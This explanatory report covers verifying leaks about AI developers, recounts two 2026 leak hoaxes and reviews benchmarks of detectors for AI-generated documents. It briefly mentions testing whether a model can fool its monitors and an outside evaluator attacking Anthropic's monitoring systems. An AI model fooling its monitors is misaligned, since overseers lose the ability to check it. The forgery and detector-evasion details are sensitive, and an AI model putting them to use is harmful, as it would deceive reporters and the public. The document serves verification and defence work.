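# AI forgeries and false insiders: verifying leaks about AI developers

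## What has to be verified in a leak, and what cheap forgery changes

A leak is information that someone discloses from inside an organisation without its permission. Leaks about AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable AI models, usually have a source and a claim, and often an artefact. The source presents themselves as an insider, meaning a current or former employee or contractor with direct access to what they disclose. The claim might be that the company already uses a model it has not announced, that managers overrode the safety team before a launch, or that a model failed a private test. The artefact is an item that the source offers as proof, such as a document, screenshot, photograph of a staff badge, email or recording. Anyone with a generative AI tool can now make a plausible artefact in minutes, which has changed how much an artefact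 is worth as evidence.

Outsiders rely on leaks because they can see so little of what AI developers do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) lists what developers should report about the models they use for their own research, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Nobody can learn most of this by examining a released product. That includes how long the models work without a human steering them, what share of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested if a model can consistently fool its monitors.

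The law fills only part of the gap. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to describe how they have used each model. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal use should be made public. Developers sometimes give outsiders access. David Rein of the evaluator METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But this access requires the company's consent. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the result as an information asymmetry between insiders and outsiders, and recommends requiring developers to share test results and safety documentation with selected outsiders. Where such rules are missing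 or weak, outsiders may learn a fact only if an employee discloses it.

### Three separate questions

Whoever receives a leak has to answer three questions:

- Is the source an insider?
- Is the artefact genuine?
- Is the claim true?

These questions often have different answers, though a yes to any of them makes the others more likely. Two days before the final vote in the 2017 French presidential election, Russian military intelligence leaked emails related to Emmanuel Macron's campaign. The leakers were not insiders, but according to the journalist Casey Newton in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, some of the emails were authentic, and these made the phony ones more convincing.

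The reverse can easily happen too. An engineer who knows that a model failed a safety test might mock up a screenshot of the result, because capturing the real one would leave a trace. The source is then an insider and the claim is true, but the artefact is forged. Or an insider might pass on a real internal memo whose writer had misread the test, in which case the source and the artefact are genuine but the claim is false.

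Showing that an artefact is forged does not show that the claim it supports is false. In 2004 the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast allegations about George W. Bush's time in the Texas Air National Guard that rested on forged documents. Exposing the forgery removed the support for the allegations, but it could not on its own establish what Bush had or had not done.

In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for images between where a file came from, how it was made, and whether what it depicts happened. One of their cases is a video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. The publisher had labelled it as AI-generated, but the collapse was invented and the authorities detained the publisher anyway. Testing a file's origin or how it was made doesn't establish whether the event it depicts happened.

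### Named and anonymous insiders

Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 show how easy it is to verify a source who gives their name. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

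Coxon's employment was never in doubt, although neither company immediately answered requests for comment and Coxon did not answer them at all. Two current Anthropic employees replied to him in agreement. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote publicly that "Jacob is correct here". Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026) notes that Coxon's name also appears in the author list of an older public document, the GPT-4o system card, in which OpenAI described that model's safety testing. An impostor would have had to fake all of this in public, in front of people who knew the real Coxon.

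David Robinson's departure from OpenAI was similar. He gave his reasons in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, and a week later he told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years at the company and led the safety reports for 12 launches. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the criticism by saying that the company was tightening the security of its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

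The two men offered criticism more than a leak in the strict sense, and knowing their names did not settle whether they were right. Coxon's central claim is a forecast about superhuman systems, which his three years in the industry make worth hearing but cannot prove. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His estimate is good evidence that a senior person at Anthropic believes the danger is real, but much weaker evidence of how large it is.

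Coxon and Robinson had also already decided to leave. An employee who wants to keep the job, or to hand over confidential material, is in a different position. On 1 October, two days before Robinson's essay appeared, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported OpenAI's statement that its investigation had confirmed policy violations. The three had allegedly shared information with an outside AI safety group, according to Washenko (2026), *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*. Whatever the merits of that decision, colleagues thinking of talking to outsiders will have noticed it. Legal protection may not reassure them much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of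 these models, and it treats the position of contractors as an open question.

Many sources stay anonymous, which makes it hard to confirm that they are insiders, because most proofs of employment also reveal identity. A name, a work email address or an account of who sat in a particular meeting would satisfy a reporter, but it would also identify the source to the employer's investigators. A careful source therefore removes detail until the evidence fits many people at the company equally well. That group is called the anonymity set. A larger set makes the source safer, but it usually leaves the reporter knowing less about what the source could have seen. A false insider, meaning a person or account that pretends to have inside access, can take advantage of this custom by refusing to give a name for a reason that reporters respect.

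### How much a piece of evidence should count

A reporter who cannot settle any of the three questions outright can still ask how far a new piece of evidence should move their opinion. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the answer:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the probability that the leak is genuine divided by the probability that it is not. The prior odds are the odds before the reporter considers the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the leak is genuine divided by its probability if the leak is fabricated. The probability that the leak is genuine equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

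Suppose, for illustration, that one tip in five is genuine and that 30% of genuine tips include a long technical document. Suppose also that only 1% of fakes included one when forgers had to write it by hand. The prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and the likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.01 = 30, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 30 = 7.5. The probability that a tip with a document is genuine is then 7.5 / 8.5, or about 88%.

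Now suppose that fake tips include such a document 30% of the time, as genuine tips do. The ratio is then 1, so the document provides no evidence and the probability stays at 20%.

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 tips, of which 200 are genuine, and 60 of the genuine tips come with a document. When forgery is hard, 8 of the 800 fake tips also come with one, so an editor reads 68 documents to find 60 genuine leaks. When forgery is easy, 240 of the fakes come with one, and the editor reads 300 documents to find the same 60.

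| Share of fakes with a long technical document | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a tip with such a document is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 88% |
| 5% | 6 | 60% |
| 10% | 3 | 43% |
| 30% | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 11% |

The probability that a leak with a document is real drops most while few fakes include one. By the time one fake in ten has a document, that probability has already fallen below a half. If fabricators attach documents more often than real insiders do, a document becomes a reason for suspicion. This is plausible because real insiders take a risk with every page they copy, which fabricators don't have to do.

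The formula is easy to misuse when a leak contains several artefacts. Multiplying the ratio for a badge by the ratio for a memo is valid only if a forger who has faked one is no more likely to have faked the other. With current tools, that assumption is plainly wrong. Google's image model Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and can keep five characters consistent across images, and Wu and colleagues conclude that agreement between images made from common references is weak corroboration. A matching badge, memo and chat screenshot may amount to one piece of evidence.

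The ratio also depends on whether the question is if an email is authentic or if its claim is true. Strong evidence that the email is authentic raises the odds of the claim by an amount that depends on whether the writer knew what they were talking about.

### Effort as evidence

A long document like the one in the example used to be evidence of effort. Platformer describes a real case, in which a hoaxer posing as a whistleblower at a food-delivery company sent Newton an 18-page technical paper and a photograph of a badge. Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found such a paper highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to put together. A generator can now produce the paper within minutes and the badge within seconds.

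Economists call this pattern costly signalling, following work that Michael Spence published in 1973. A signal is informative when people who have some quality can send it more easily than people who lack it. Leaked documents once fitted this description well, because the insider copied an existing document while the forger had to invent one. AI has removed most of the forger's work. The insider's main burden was always the danger of getting caught, and that danger is no lower than before.

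Nobody appears to have measured how easier forgery affects leaks, but there are good data from a market where people also judged strangers by their writing. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short coding jobs with a written proposal. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26 (bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250). Afterwards that advantage fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting whether the worker would complete the job. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of the earlier market without written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

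*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports a result from the same platform, Freelancer.com, that is more worrying for honest sources. After the platform launched an AI tool for writing cover letters in April 2023, the correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, and it fell for letters written both with and without the tool. Employers could not tell the two apart, so workers who still wrote their own lost credit for the effort. Employers then relied more on the platform's reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues think this may favour established workers over newcomers.

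The parallel between cover letters and leaks has limits. The 19% and 14% come from a simulation in which the signal vanishes completely, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. But the mechanism only requires that readers cannot tell work that took little effort from work that took a lot, which is at least as true of a leaked memo as of a cover letter. Employers could also fall back on reputation scores, much as a reporter can rely on the track record of a source they have known for years. An engineer who contacts a newsroom anonymously for the first time with a real document has no such record, and probably loses the most.

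Easy forgery therefore leads people both to accept fakes and to dismiss genuine evidence. When people know that fakes are common, anyone accused on genuine evidence gains an advantage, which researchers call the liar's dividend.

### Evidence that is still costly to forge

An artefact regains its value as evidence if it has some feature that a forger can't easily reproduce, and most of the technical remedies are meant to supply one. A detector is software that estimates from a file's content whether AI made it. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output for a matching reader to find; Google's is called SynthID. A missing watermark proves little, since the file may come from a camera or from a generator that doesn't add one. Content credentials are signed records, attached to a file under a standard called C2PA, that state how it was made and edited. Emails can carry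 a DKIM signature, added by the sending mail server, which shows the sending domain and that the signed parts are unaltered.

All of these concern the artefact. For verifying the source, cryptographers offer zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, someone could use one to prove that they work at a company without revealing which employee they are.

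## Two fabricated leaks: the delivery-app whistleblower and the OpenAI advertisement

Two hoaxes from early 2026 show how people fabricate leaks. In January, someone posing as an engineer at a food-delivery company sent Casey Newton the fake badge and the 18-page paper mentioned above. In February, someone posing as a frustrated worker released what they said was an OpenAI advertisement that the company had pulled at the last minute. The January hoaxer relied on AI for most of the evidence, while the February hoax centered on footage of a real film actor.

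### The delivery-app whistleblower

On 2 January 2026 a new Reddit account named Trowaway_whistleblow posted a 586-word confession. The writer claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a large, unnamed food-delivery app. They alleged that the company slowed ordinary deliveries to make paid priority orders look faster, and that it charged customers a "regulatory response fee" and spent the money on lobbying against drivers' unions. The most shocking allegation was that the company used drivers' habits to calculate a "desperation score" for how badly they needed money, then stopped showing well-paid orders to the most desperate drivers because they would accept bad ones anyway.

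The post reached Reddit's front page. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* reported more than 87,000 upvotes and roughly 5,000 comments there, and more than 36 million views on X. *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026) says some news outlets lent the allegations credibility. The poster had not named a company. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, wrote on X on 3 January that the post was not about DoorDash. Andrew Macdonald, the Uber executive responsible for Uber Eats, wrote the same about his company and added that he suspected the whole thing was made up.

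Newton read the post that weekend and sent the account his contact details on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. As he tells it in Platformer, a reply came nine minutes later. The source said other news organisations had wanted personal information that was too risky to share, and offered a photograph of an employee badge with the name hidden. Newton thought the badge looked plausible and asked what else the source had. The source said they were afraid of getting caught, but a few minutes later agreed to look.

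The next morning, a Sunday, the source sent a document titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". The cover credited Uber's "Marketplace Dynamics Group, Behavioral Economics Division" and was dated 14 October 2024, and every page was marked "Confidential". Most of it described the technical design of an AI system that could produce the desperation score. Later pages backed up the other allegations in the Reddit post. One passage described "Greyballing" protocols for evading regulators, apparently a reference to Greyball, a real tool that Uber once used to hide from them. The proposals became lurid toward the end, where Uber would use Apple Watch data to find drivers in distress and listen through their phones for crying or arguments so that it could adjust its offers.

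The source then began to hurry Newton, saying other reporters had the document and asking when he expected to publish. Other reporters did have it, and Alex Shultz of Hard Reset also exchanged Signal messages with the hoaxer. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes Shultz's conclusion that the hoaxer was passing the document around hoping somebody would publish a libellous scoop about Uber Eats.

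Newton asked whether any current or former colleague could help him understand the paper. "Not really," the source replied. Newton then uploaded the badge image to Google's Gemini, which can check images for a SynthID watermark. The check indicated that Google AI had edited or generated most or all of the image. When Newton said he would need a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted the Signal account a few hours later.

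The Verge's *That viral Reddit post about food delivery apps was an AI scam* (2026) describes a similar exchange. Its reporter received a badge photograph over Signal, found the same watermark, and later saw a notice that the person was no longer using the app. Shultz also lost contact soon after he started asking whether the document was authentic.

According to TBPN Digest's *Casey Newton debunks viral Reddit hoax accusing Uber and DoorDash* (2026), Newton said in an interview that an NBC News reporter had told him the hoaxer used Nano Banana to turn the reporter's real staff badge into an Uber Eats one. She had presumably sent the hoaxer a photograph of it to prove that she was a journalist. The story is second-hand, but it fits Gemini's answer, which allowed for an edited photograph as well as an invented one. Starting from a photograph of a real badge would also help explain why the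 fake looked plausible.

### What misled Newton

Newton admits that the document fooled him at first. It was full of charts, diagrams and formulas, and it resembled many AI papers he had read and perhaps half understood. He didn't have the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. He was also about to return from vacation and eager for a scoop, and this was exactly the kind of story his newsletter exists to cover.

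The allegations also fitted what people already knew about the industry. DoorDash had taken drivers' tips, and Uber had run Greyball. Los Deliveristas Unidos, a New York delivery workers' group, said in Restaurant Business' *A dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes a nerve* that the claims matched a pattern its members knew all too well. This history justifies higher prior odds that a delivery company has done something similar. But a hoaxer can read about the same scandals and write them into the story, so the resemblance to Greyball was about as likely in a fake as in a genuine document and should have added almost nothing to Newton's confidence.

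### What exposed the fake

The clues that people later listed vary considerably in strength. Newton came to see the nine-minute reply as an early warning sign, and Nabeel Qureshi asked on X whether any software engineer would use "library wifi" to cover their tracks. Both details are slightly odd, but they would not be surprising from a frightened person who had just posted something explosive and had little experience of hiding.

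Several people noticed that the original post was in much better English than the hoaxer's later messages, which were short and full of spelling mistakes. This suggests that a language model wrote or polished the post. Of the eight tools The Verge tried, five rated the text as likely AI-generated, two rated it as human and ChatGPT gave no clear verdict. But even a perfect detector would not have shown whether the story was true. A commenter on Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* pointed out that an honest whistleblower might have an AI model rewrite a post to hide their writing style. An insider with weak English might do the same.

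The hoaxer also gave a contradictory account of the priority fee, describing it as purely psychological and then saying that the company slowed down everyone else's orders, which would mean the fee did buy something. Harry Campbell, who runs a website for gig drivers, told Restaurant Business that the description of priority delivery was verifiably false, because customers who pay the fee get their food first when a driver is carrying several orders. An insider might exaggerate, but an engineer who had worked on the feature should have known how it operated.

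The document's contents are better evidence. Someone at Uber had supposedly written it more than a year before the Reddit post for colleagues who needed a technical design. Yet it supported every allegation in the post, including ones about regulators and lobbying that had no obvious place in a paper on system architecture. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty genuine internal papers would support everything a source had said, and that half of forged papers would. The likelihood ratio is then 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. A reporter who had given the paper a 50% chance of being real should now give it about 9%. Much of a real document will be irrelevant to the source's claim, and the source will usually have to explain how the rest bears on it.

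Newton showed the paper to a former engineer at a ride-sharing company, who found various mistakes. The engineer also said that companies run experiments and report the findings in narrowly focused documents, and that they don't put plans to exploit people and evade regulators in writing. His last point is a little too strong as a general rule, since companies have sometimes put damaging things on paper. The document's form is stronger evidence of forgery. The engineer had spent years working with real company documents, so he could quickly spot problems that Newton could not.

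The badge gave the clearest evidence of forgery, although its watermark alone did not prove that it was fake. A real engineer might have used Google's AI to remove a name and face from a real photograph, and Google's tools could have watermarked the edited image. Uber ruled this out when it confirmed that badges with Uber Eats branding do not exist. Former Uber employees, who had less reason to protect the company, told Newton the same.

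Uber's general denial was much weaker evidence than the statement about badges. A spokesperson, Noah Edwardsen, told The Verge that the claims were fake and "dead wrong", but a company that did score its drivers' desperation would probably have said so too. Thousands of people could have contradicted the statement about badges if it had been untrue.

The Verge also had to correct its account of the badge. An earlier version, which Slashdot quotes, repeated Gemini's comments on the picture's appearance, including the odd logo, slightly misaligned words and warped colour at the edge of a border. In its correction of 5 January, The Verge explained that the evidence was the watermark, not these comments. Gemini happened to be right about the logo, but chatbots often find faults in a photograph when asked to look for them.

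### What would carry over to a leak about an AI developer

Some of the checks worked because the target was a delivery company. Customers and couriers use priority delivery every day, so Campbell could compare the hoaxer's description with what happens on an ordinary order. Outsiders can't make that comparison for a model that OpenAI or Anthropic uses only internally.

Most of the hoaxer's method would easily work for a fake leak about an AI developer. The desperation score was supposedly software on a company's servers, where the people it affected couldn't see it, and Restaurant Business blames this lack of transparency for much of the rumour about delivery apps. A secret model or a suppressed safety test would be hidden in the same way. A dense technical paper would be even more convincing from an AI developer than from Uber, because AI developers publish many real ones that a forger could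 imitate. The public resignations and complaints of the past year would provide a background of real trouble. A forger could also work from photographs of staff badges that employees have posted.

Reporters would have the advantage that many researchers outside the large companies can read a paper on training or evaluation and notice when the mathematics is meaningless. But they would find it harder to get a straight answer from the company. Uber and DoorDash were willing to deny everything at once, whereas a developer with several unannounced models may prefer not to comment on any rumours about them, because denying only the false ones would reveal which ones were true.

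### The shelved Super Bowl advertisement

The February hoax did concern an AI developer, OpenAI, which denied it immediately. The company really was working on a device. Business Insider's *A Reddit poster claimed to leak a shelved ad* notes that OpenAI had paid roughly $6.5 billion for the hardware startup of Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, and that Ive had said in November a product would be available in less than two years. On 6 February, two days before the Super Bowl, Android Authority's *OpenAI may turn on a Dime* (2026) reported a tip that OpenAI would soon reveal earbuds called Dime.

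People were already watching OpenAI's advertising closely. Anthropic had bought Super Bowl time to mock advertisements in chatbots, which OpenAI was testing, and OpenAI's executives had responded publicly. Fortune (2026) reports that in the days before the game, the quarrel led to trolling and invented headlines on X, and the technology show TBPN put up a parody website called Claude With Ads. Amid all this, a strange story about an OpenAI commercial did not stand out much.

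As the Super Bowl was ending on 8 February, screenshots of a Reddit thread began to spread. The poster, wineheda, wrote as an employee frustrated that OpenAI had not run an advertisement they had worked on. They claimed that OpenAI had instead shown a commercial for Codex, its coding tool. While complaining, they appeared to leak the whole video by accident. It showed the actor Alexander Skarsgård wearing silver earbuds and handling a shiny, rounded object. According to Far Out's *OpenAI denounce hoax Alexander Skarsgård Super Bowl advert*, the slogan was "Dime. Almost time".

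Making the leak look accidental was clever. Someone who seems to have exposed a file by mistake while complaining to strangers appears to have asked for nothing, so they invite fewer questions about their identity and motives than a source who approaches a reporter. Readers can also feel that they found the secret themselves.

The hoaxers had also prepared a headline saying that OpenAI had changed its Super Bowl commercial at the last minute. It carried the name of Gillian Follett, a reporter at the trade publication Ad Age, who said she had written no such article. OpenAI's chief marketing officer, Kate Rouch, said the hoaxers had built an "entire fake website" to go with the headline. Someone who searched for confirmation of the Reddit post could have found what looked like independent reporting.

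They had been arranging publicity for at least a week. Lawler (2026), in *OpenAI’s supposedly ‘leaked’ Super Bowl ad*, describes an email that the technology commentator Max Weinbach had received about a week earlier. The sender proposed that he promote a tweet about an OpenAI hardware teaser with Skarsgård, and apparently did pay $1,146.12. Business Insider's *An OpenAI ad hoax mystery just got a new twist* found three more content creators who had received similar offers. In early February, a marketing agency called BrandWorks had offered them money for posts about a Super Bowl campaign "in partnership with OpenAI". The agency advertises that it builds viral launch campaigns for technology companies. It is unclear whether it knew that OpenAI had nothing to do with the campaign.

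People who probably believed the video was real then spread it. Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, posted about it, as did other well-known accounts. Business Insider counted thousands of posts on X, some with more than 100,000 views.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the story "fake news", and company spokesperson Lindsay McCallum Rémy wrote that it was "totally fake". A crew appears to have filmed the video with Skarsgård, though many readers probably took these denials to mean that an AI model had generated it. His press representative told Marketing Brew (*About that AI Bowl*, 2026) that the footage was real and showed the actor. His representatives also told Business Insider that he had starred in the video, and sent it a short behind-the-scenes clip.

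This is strong evidence, because an actor's representatives would have good reason to disown a deepfake of their client rather than vouch for it. It does not rule out some use of AI in the editing, for example on the shiny object. But the performance was real, and the false claim was about who had commissioned it.

A detector would not have helped here and could have done harm. A perfect detector would have reported that the actor was real, and a reader might easily have taken that as confirmation of the leak. A hoaxer can fake a leak about an AI company without AI imagery by attaching a false story to a real recording, as people did with old photographs and borrowed film clips long before image generators existed.

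Companies sometimes deny true leaks, but OpenAI's denial deserved some weight. If the advertisement had been real, OpenAI would have been denying a product it meant to sell, and the film crew, the agency and eventually its customers would have known the denial was false. Other people also contradicted parts of the story independently of the company. Follett disowned the article, and Weinbach had published screenshots of the email. Lawler noticed that the account that had "found" the video was brand new. He also looked up wineheda's history in the Internet Archive and found that a year earlier the user had been trying to expand a bookkeeping business in Santa Monica, which made a sudden job on OpenAI's hardware advertising hard to believe.

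It was clear within hours that OpenAI was not involved in the video, but on 11 February Marketing Brew still could not say who had made it, and the motive remained unknown. The identity and motive of whoever was behind the delivery hoax are also unknown. Newton thought the most likely culprit was a bored teenager, though he also wondered whether someone had hoped to profit from a bet or a fall in share prices.

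### How the two hoaxes compare

| | Delivery-app hoax | OpenAI advertisement hoax |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The engineer, the badge, the 18-page paper and probably the wording of the post | The aggrieved worker, OpenAI's involvement, the Ad Age story and its website |
| Real | Earlier scandals at delivery companies; reportedly the staff badge behind the fake one | Skarsgård's performance; OpenAI's plans for a device |
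| Probable cost | Some hours over a weekend and little or no money | A film shoot, an actor's fee and paid promotion |
| Main evidence against it | The watermark, Uber's statement about badges, an engineer's reading of the paper | Denials by OpenAI and the Ad Age reporter, the promotion emails, the Reddit user's history |
| Time from Reddit post to exposure | About three days | A few hours |

The costs are estimates, since nobody has published a budget for either hoax, but the February one must have cost much more. One payment to a promoter for a tweet was probably more than the January hoaxer spent in total. Skarsgård's fee and the filming would have added to the cost.

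The cheap hoax nevertheless lasted longer and took up more of reporters' time. Journalists at Platformer, Hard Reset, The Verge and NBC News all dealt with the same person over a few days. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that the invented story had taken up hours he could have spent on real leads. Companies had to respond too, and DoorDash published a five-point rebuttal that, according to Axios, it wrote for AI chatbots as well as for customers and journalists. Elizabeth Jarvis-Shean, DoorDash's chief corporate affairs officer, said the company would have responded the same way had it known from the start that the post was fake.

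The difference in time is probably due mainly to how much each hoaxer named. The February story named a company, a famous actor, a trade publication and one of its reporters. Each could be asked whether it was true, and several spoke up without being asked. The original January post named nobody, and it became easy to test only when the hoaxer, pressed for proof, produced a badge and a document that pointed to Uber.

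A forger who wants a false leak about an AI developer to last therefore has good reason to keep it vague and to refuse when a reporter asks for more. Unfortunately, a real insider who is afraid of losing their job has good reason to do the same.

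## How well software and people detect synthetic documents and voices

Newton could expose the Uber Eats badge quickly because the hoaxer had used a Google tool that adds a watermark. If a forger uses a tool that adds none, a reporter can judge the file only by its content, whether by running a detector, asking an expert, or looking and listening for themselves. Researchers tested all three methods in 2025 and 2026, and the results were mostly poor for the kinds of artefact that leakers send.

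### What image models can now produce

Image generators used to garble text, so anyone could spot a fake memo by its misspelt words. The models that Wu and colleagues reviewed in October 2026 handle text much better. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 renders text in many languages and accepts corrections over several turns, so a user can fix one wrong word without redrawing the page. Google's Nano Banana 2 can search the web for images while it works, which helps it copy a company's real logo. Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 accepts up to ten reference images and can run on the user's own computer, where no provider can refuse a request or keep a record of it. These descriptions come mostly from the models' makers. Chinese journalists tried such edits themselves in April 2026, replacing portraits, names and dates on images of identity documents.

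Image generators make mistakes in text. In *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked four generators for pages containing particular percentages, sums of money and names, then counted how many of these items text-recognition software could read back. The software read back 70% of the items from GPT-Image-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and 42% from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2. A fake table of test results may therefore contain a wrong digit, though a forger who proofreads it can correct the mistake.

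Images that match one another are weak corroboration, because a forger can give an image generator the same portrait, logo and page template as references for each one. A badge, a photograph of a desk and a screenshot of a chat would then match equally well whether the project they showed was real or invented, so the likelihood ratio for the match is close to 1. A match with information the forger did not have, such as a room number that a second employee can confirm, would be stronger evidence.

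### What a detector measures

Most detectors look for traces of how an image was generated. Many generators first make a small, compressed version of the picture and then enlarge it, which leaves slight regularities between neighbouring pixels. Some detectors compare neighbouring pixels directly. Others split the image into low frequencies (smooth areas of colour) and high frequencies (sharp edges), and look for odd patterns in the high ones. Newer detectors often start from a large vision model already trained on a huge number of pictures. A reporter can also show the image to a chatbot and ask whether it is real.

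Text interferes with these methods because the sharp edges of letters fill a page with legitimate high-frequency detail, which mixes with the generator's faint traces. Most detectors were also trained on photographs of people, animals and landscapes, which contain few words.

A detector usually gives an image a score between 0 and 1 and labels it fake if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5. It can pass a fake or reject a genuine image, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each mistake. If half the test images are real, a detector that labels every image real is 50% accurate but catches no fakes.

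Anyone can also forge a document without AI, by typing a false memo in a word processor or by changing the words on a web page in their browser and taking a screenshot. Even a perfect AI detector would not flag these forgeries.

### Tests on screenshots and documents

The real half of TextFake consists of 8,002 screenshots and 1,998 photographs or scans of paper, collected from news sites, forums and online communities. Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 fakes with a similar mix of topics and layouts. The images cover 28 languages. The team removed the metadata and saved every image in the same format, so that detectors could not rely on irrelevant differences between the two halves. They tested 14 specialised detectors and three vision-language models (chatbots that accept images) without training any on these images, and all were right less than 80% of the time.

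The table gives results for five of them. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show the likelihood ratio for each verdict, which is the probability of that verdict for a real image divided by its probability for an AI-generated one.

| Detector | Real images passed | Fakes caught | Ratio for a "real" verdict | Ratio for a "fake" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPL (best overall, 79.3%) | 82.5% | 76.2% | 3.5 | 0.23 |
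| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 50.9% | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 37.8% | 1.6 | 0.07 |
| DFFreq | 99.6% | 32.5% | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| CNNDetection | 98.4% | 10.1% | 1.1 | 0.16 |

Most of the detectors labeled nearly all the real images, and most of the fakes, as real. A "fake" verdict from Claude Sonnet 4.6 was therefore strong evidence that an image was fake, but its "real" verdict only doubled the odds that the image was real.

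The 80% ceiling applies to fakes from GPT-Image-2, the hardest of the four generators to detect and the best at rendering text. The overall scores are identical to those Zhang and colleagues list for that generator alone. On fakes from the other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right between 84% and 95% of the time and GAPL about 86%. But a careful forger would probably choose GPT-Image-2. Newer chatbots may do better than the ones in the table, although they will also face newer generators.

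Zhang and colleagues identify three ways in which detectors fail:

- **Dense text.** The accuracy of Gram-Net, a detector that examines texture, fell from 89% on the images with the least text to 46% on those with the most. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of GPT-Image-2's fake photographs of everyday scenes but only 38% of its text-heavy fakes.
- **Better lettering.** Detectors generally did worse on generators that rendered text more accurately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 95% on the generator with the worst lettering to 74% on the one with the best.
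- **Ordinary handling.** After JPEG compression, which most phones and websites apply to pictures, DFFreq labelled every image real. After the addition of random noise, it labelled almost every image fake.

The handling problem is especially bad for leaks. An insider who fears that the company logs screenshots may sensibly photograph the monitor with a personal phone instead. But photographing a screen often produces rippled bands called moiré patterns, which can make a genuine image look forged to detection software. When Zhang and colleagues added such patterns to images, DFFreq labelled 81% of the real ones fake, and even GAPL was right only half the time.

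TextFake mixes many types of image, so it is hard to tell from its results whether documents themselves cause the difficulty. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Beyond Natural Images*. They made fake versions of 545 photographs of documents and 545 ordinary photographs, using the same generators and settings for both. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector passed 95% of the real images. DDA, the strongest detector, caught 73% of the fake ordinary photographs and 59% of the fake documents.

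Fu and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues about dense text. They too found that several detectors missed more fakes in dense passages at the usual threshold of 0.5. But dense text also lowered the scores of real images, so the threshold needed to pass 95% of them was lower there. With the threshold adjusted for this, DDA caught 63% of fakes in dense passages and 45% in areas with no text. On this account, dense text contains useful traces, but the usual threshold is too high for it.

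Zhang and colleagues had argued against this explanation for their own results, because many of their detectors separated fakes from real images poorly at any threshold. Both teams may be right, since Fu and colleagues measured this on photographs of documents and TextFake is mostly screenshots. In either case, to find the right threshold a reporter would need a set of memos from the same company that they already knew to be genuine, and outsiders rarely have one.

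Fu and colleagues also built a larger collection called AIGDoc, with 27,000 synthetic images from 13 generation methods. Some are complete inventions, and others are genuine documents in which an editing model changed an amount, a date or a key term. The best existing detector, PROBE, was right 70.2% of the time on average. Training on photographs of documents instead of ordinary photographs raised the overall accuracy of the team's own detector from 79.1% to 85.3%.

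Training on documents did not help with edited "born-digital" documents, which are created on a computer and never photographed. On AIGDoc's two groups of these, PROBE scored 39% and 36%, worse than guessing. The team's detector scored 75% and 50% after training on ordinary photographs, but 66% and 50% after training on documents. Most internal memos are born digital, and changing one number in a genuine memo is probably the most dangerous kind of forgery, because a former employee who checked the layout, names and style would find them all correct.

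*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 12,095 posters, charts, receipts, tables and interface screenshots, about half of them real and half generated by GPT-Image-2. NPR, a detector that compares neighbouring pixels, was right 89% of the time, while four others scored between 50% and 58%.

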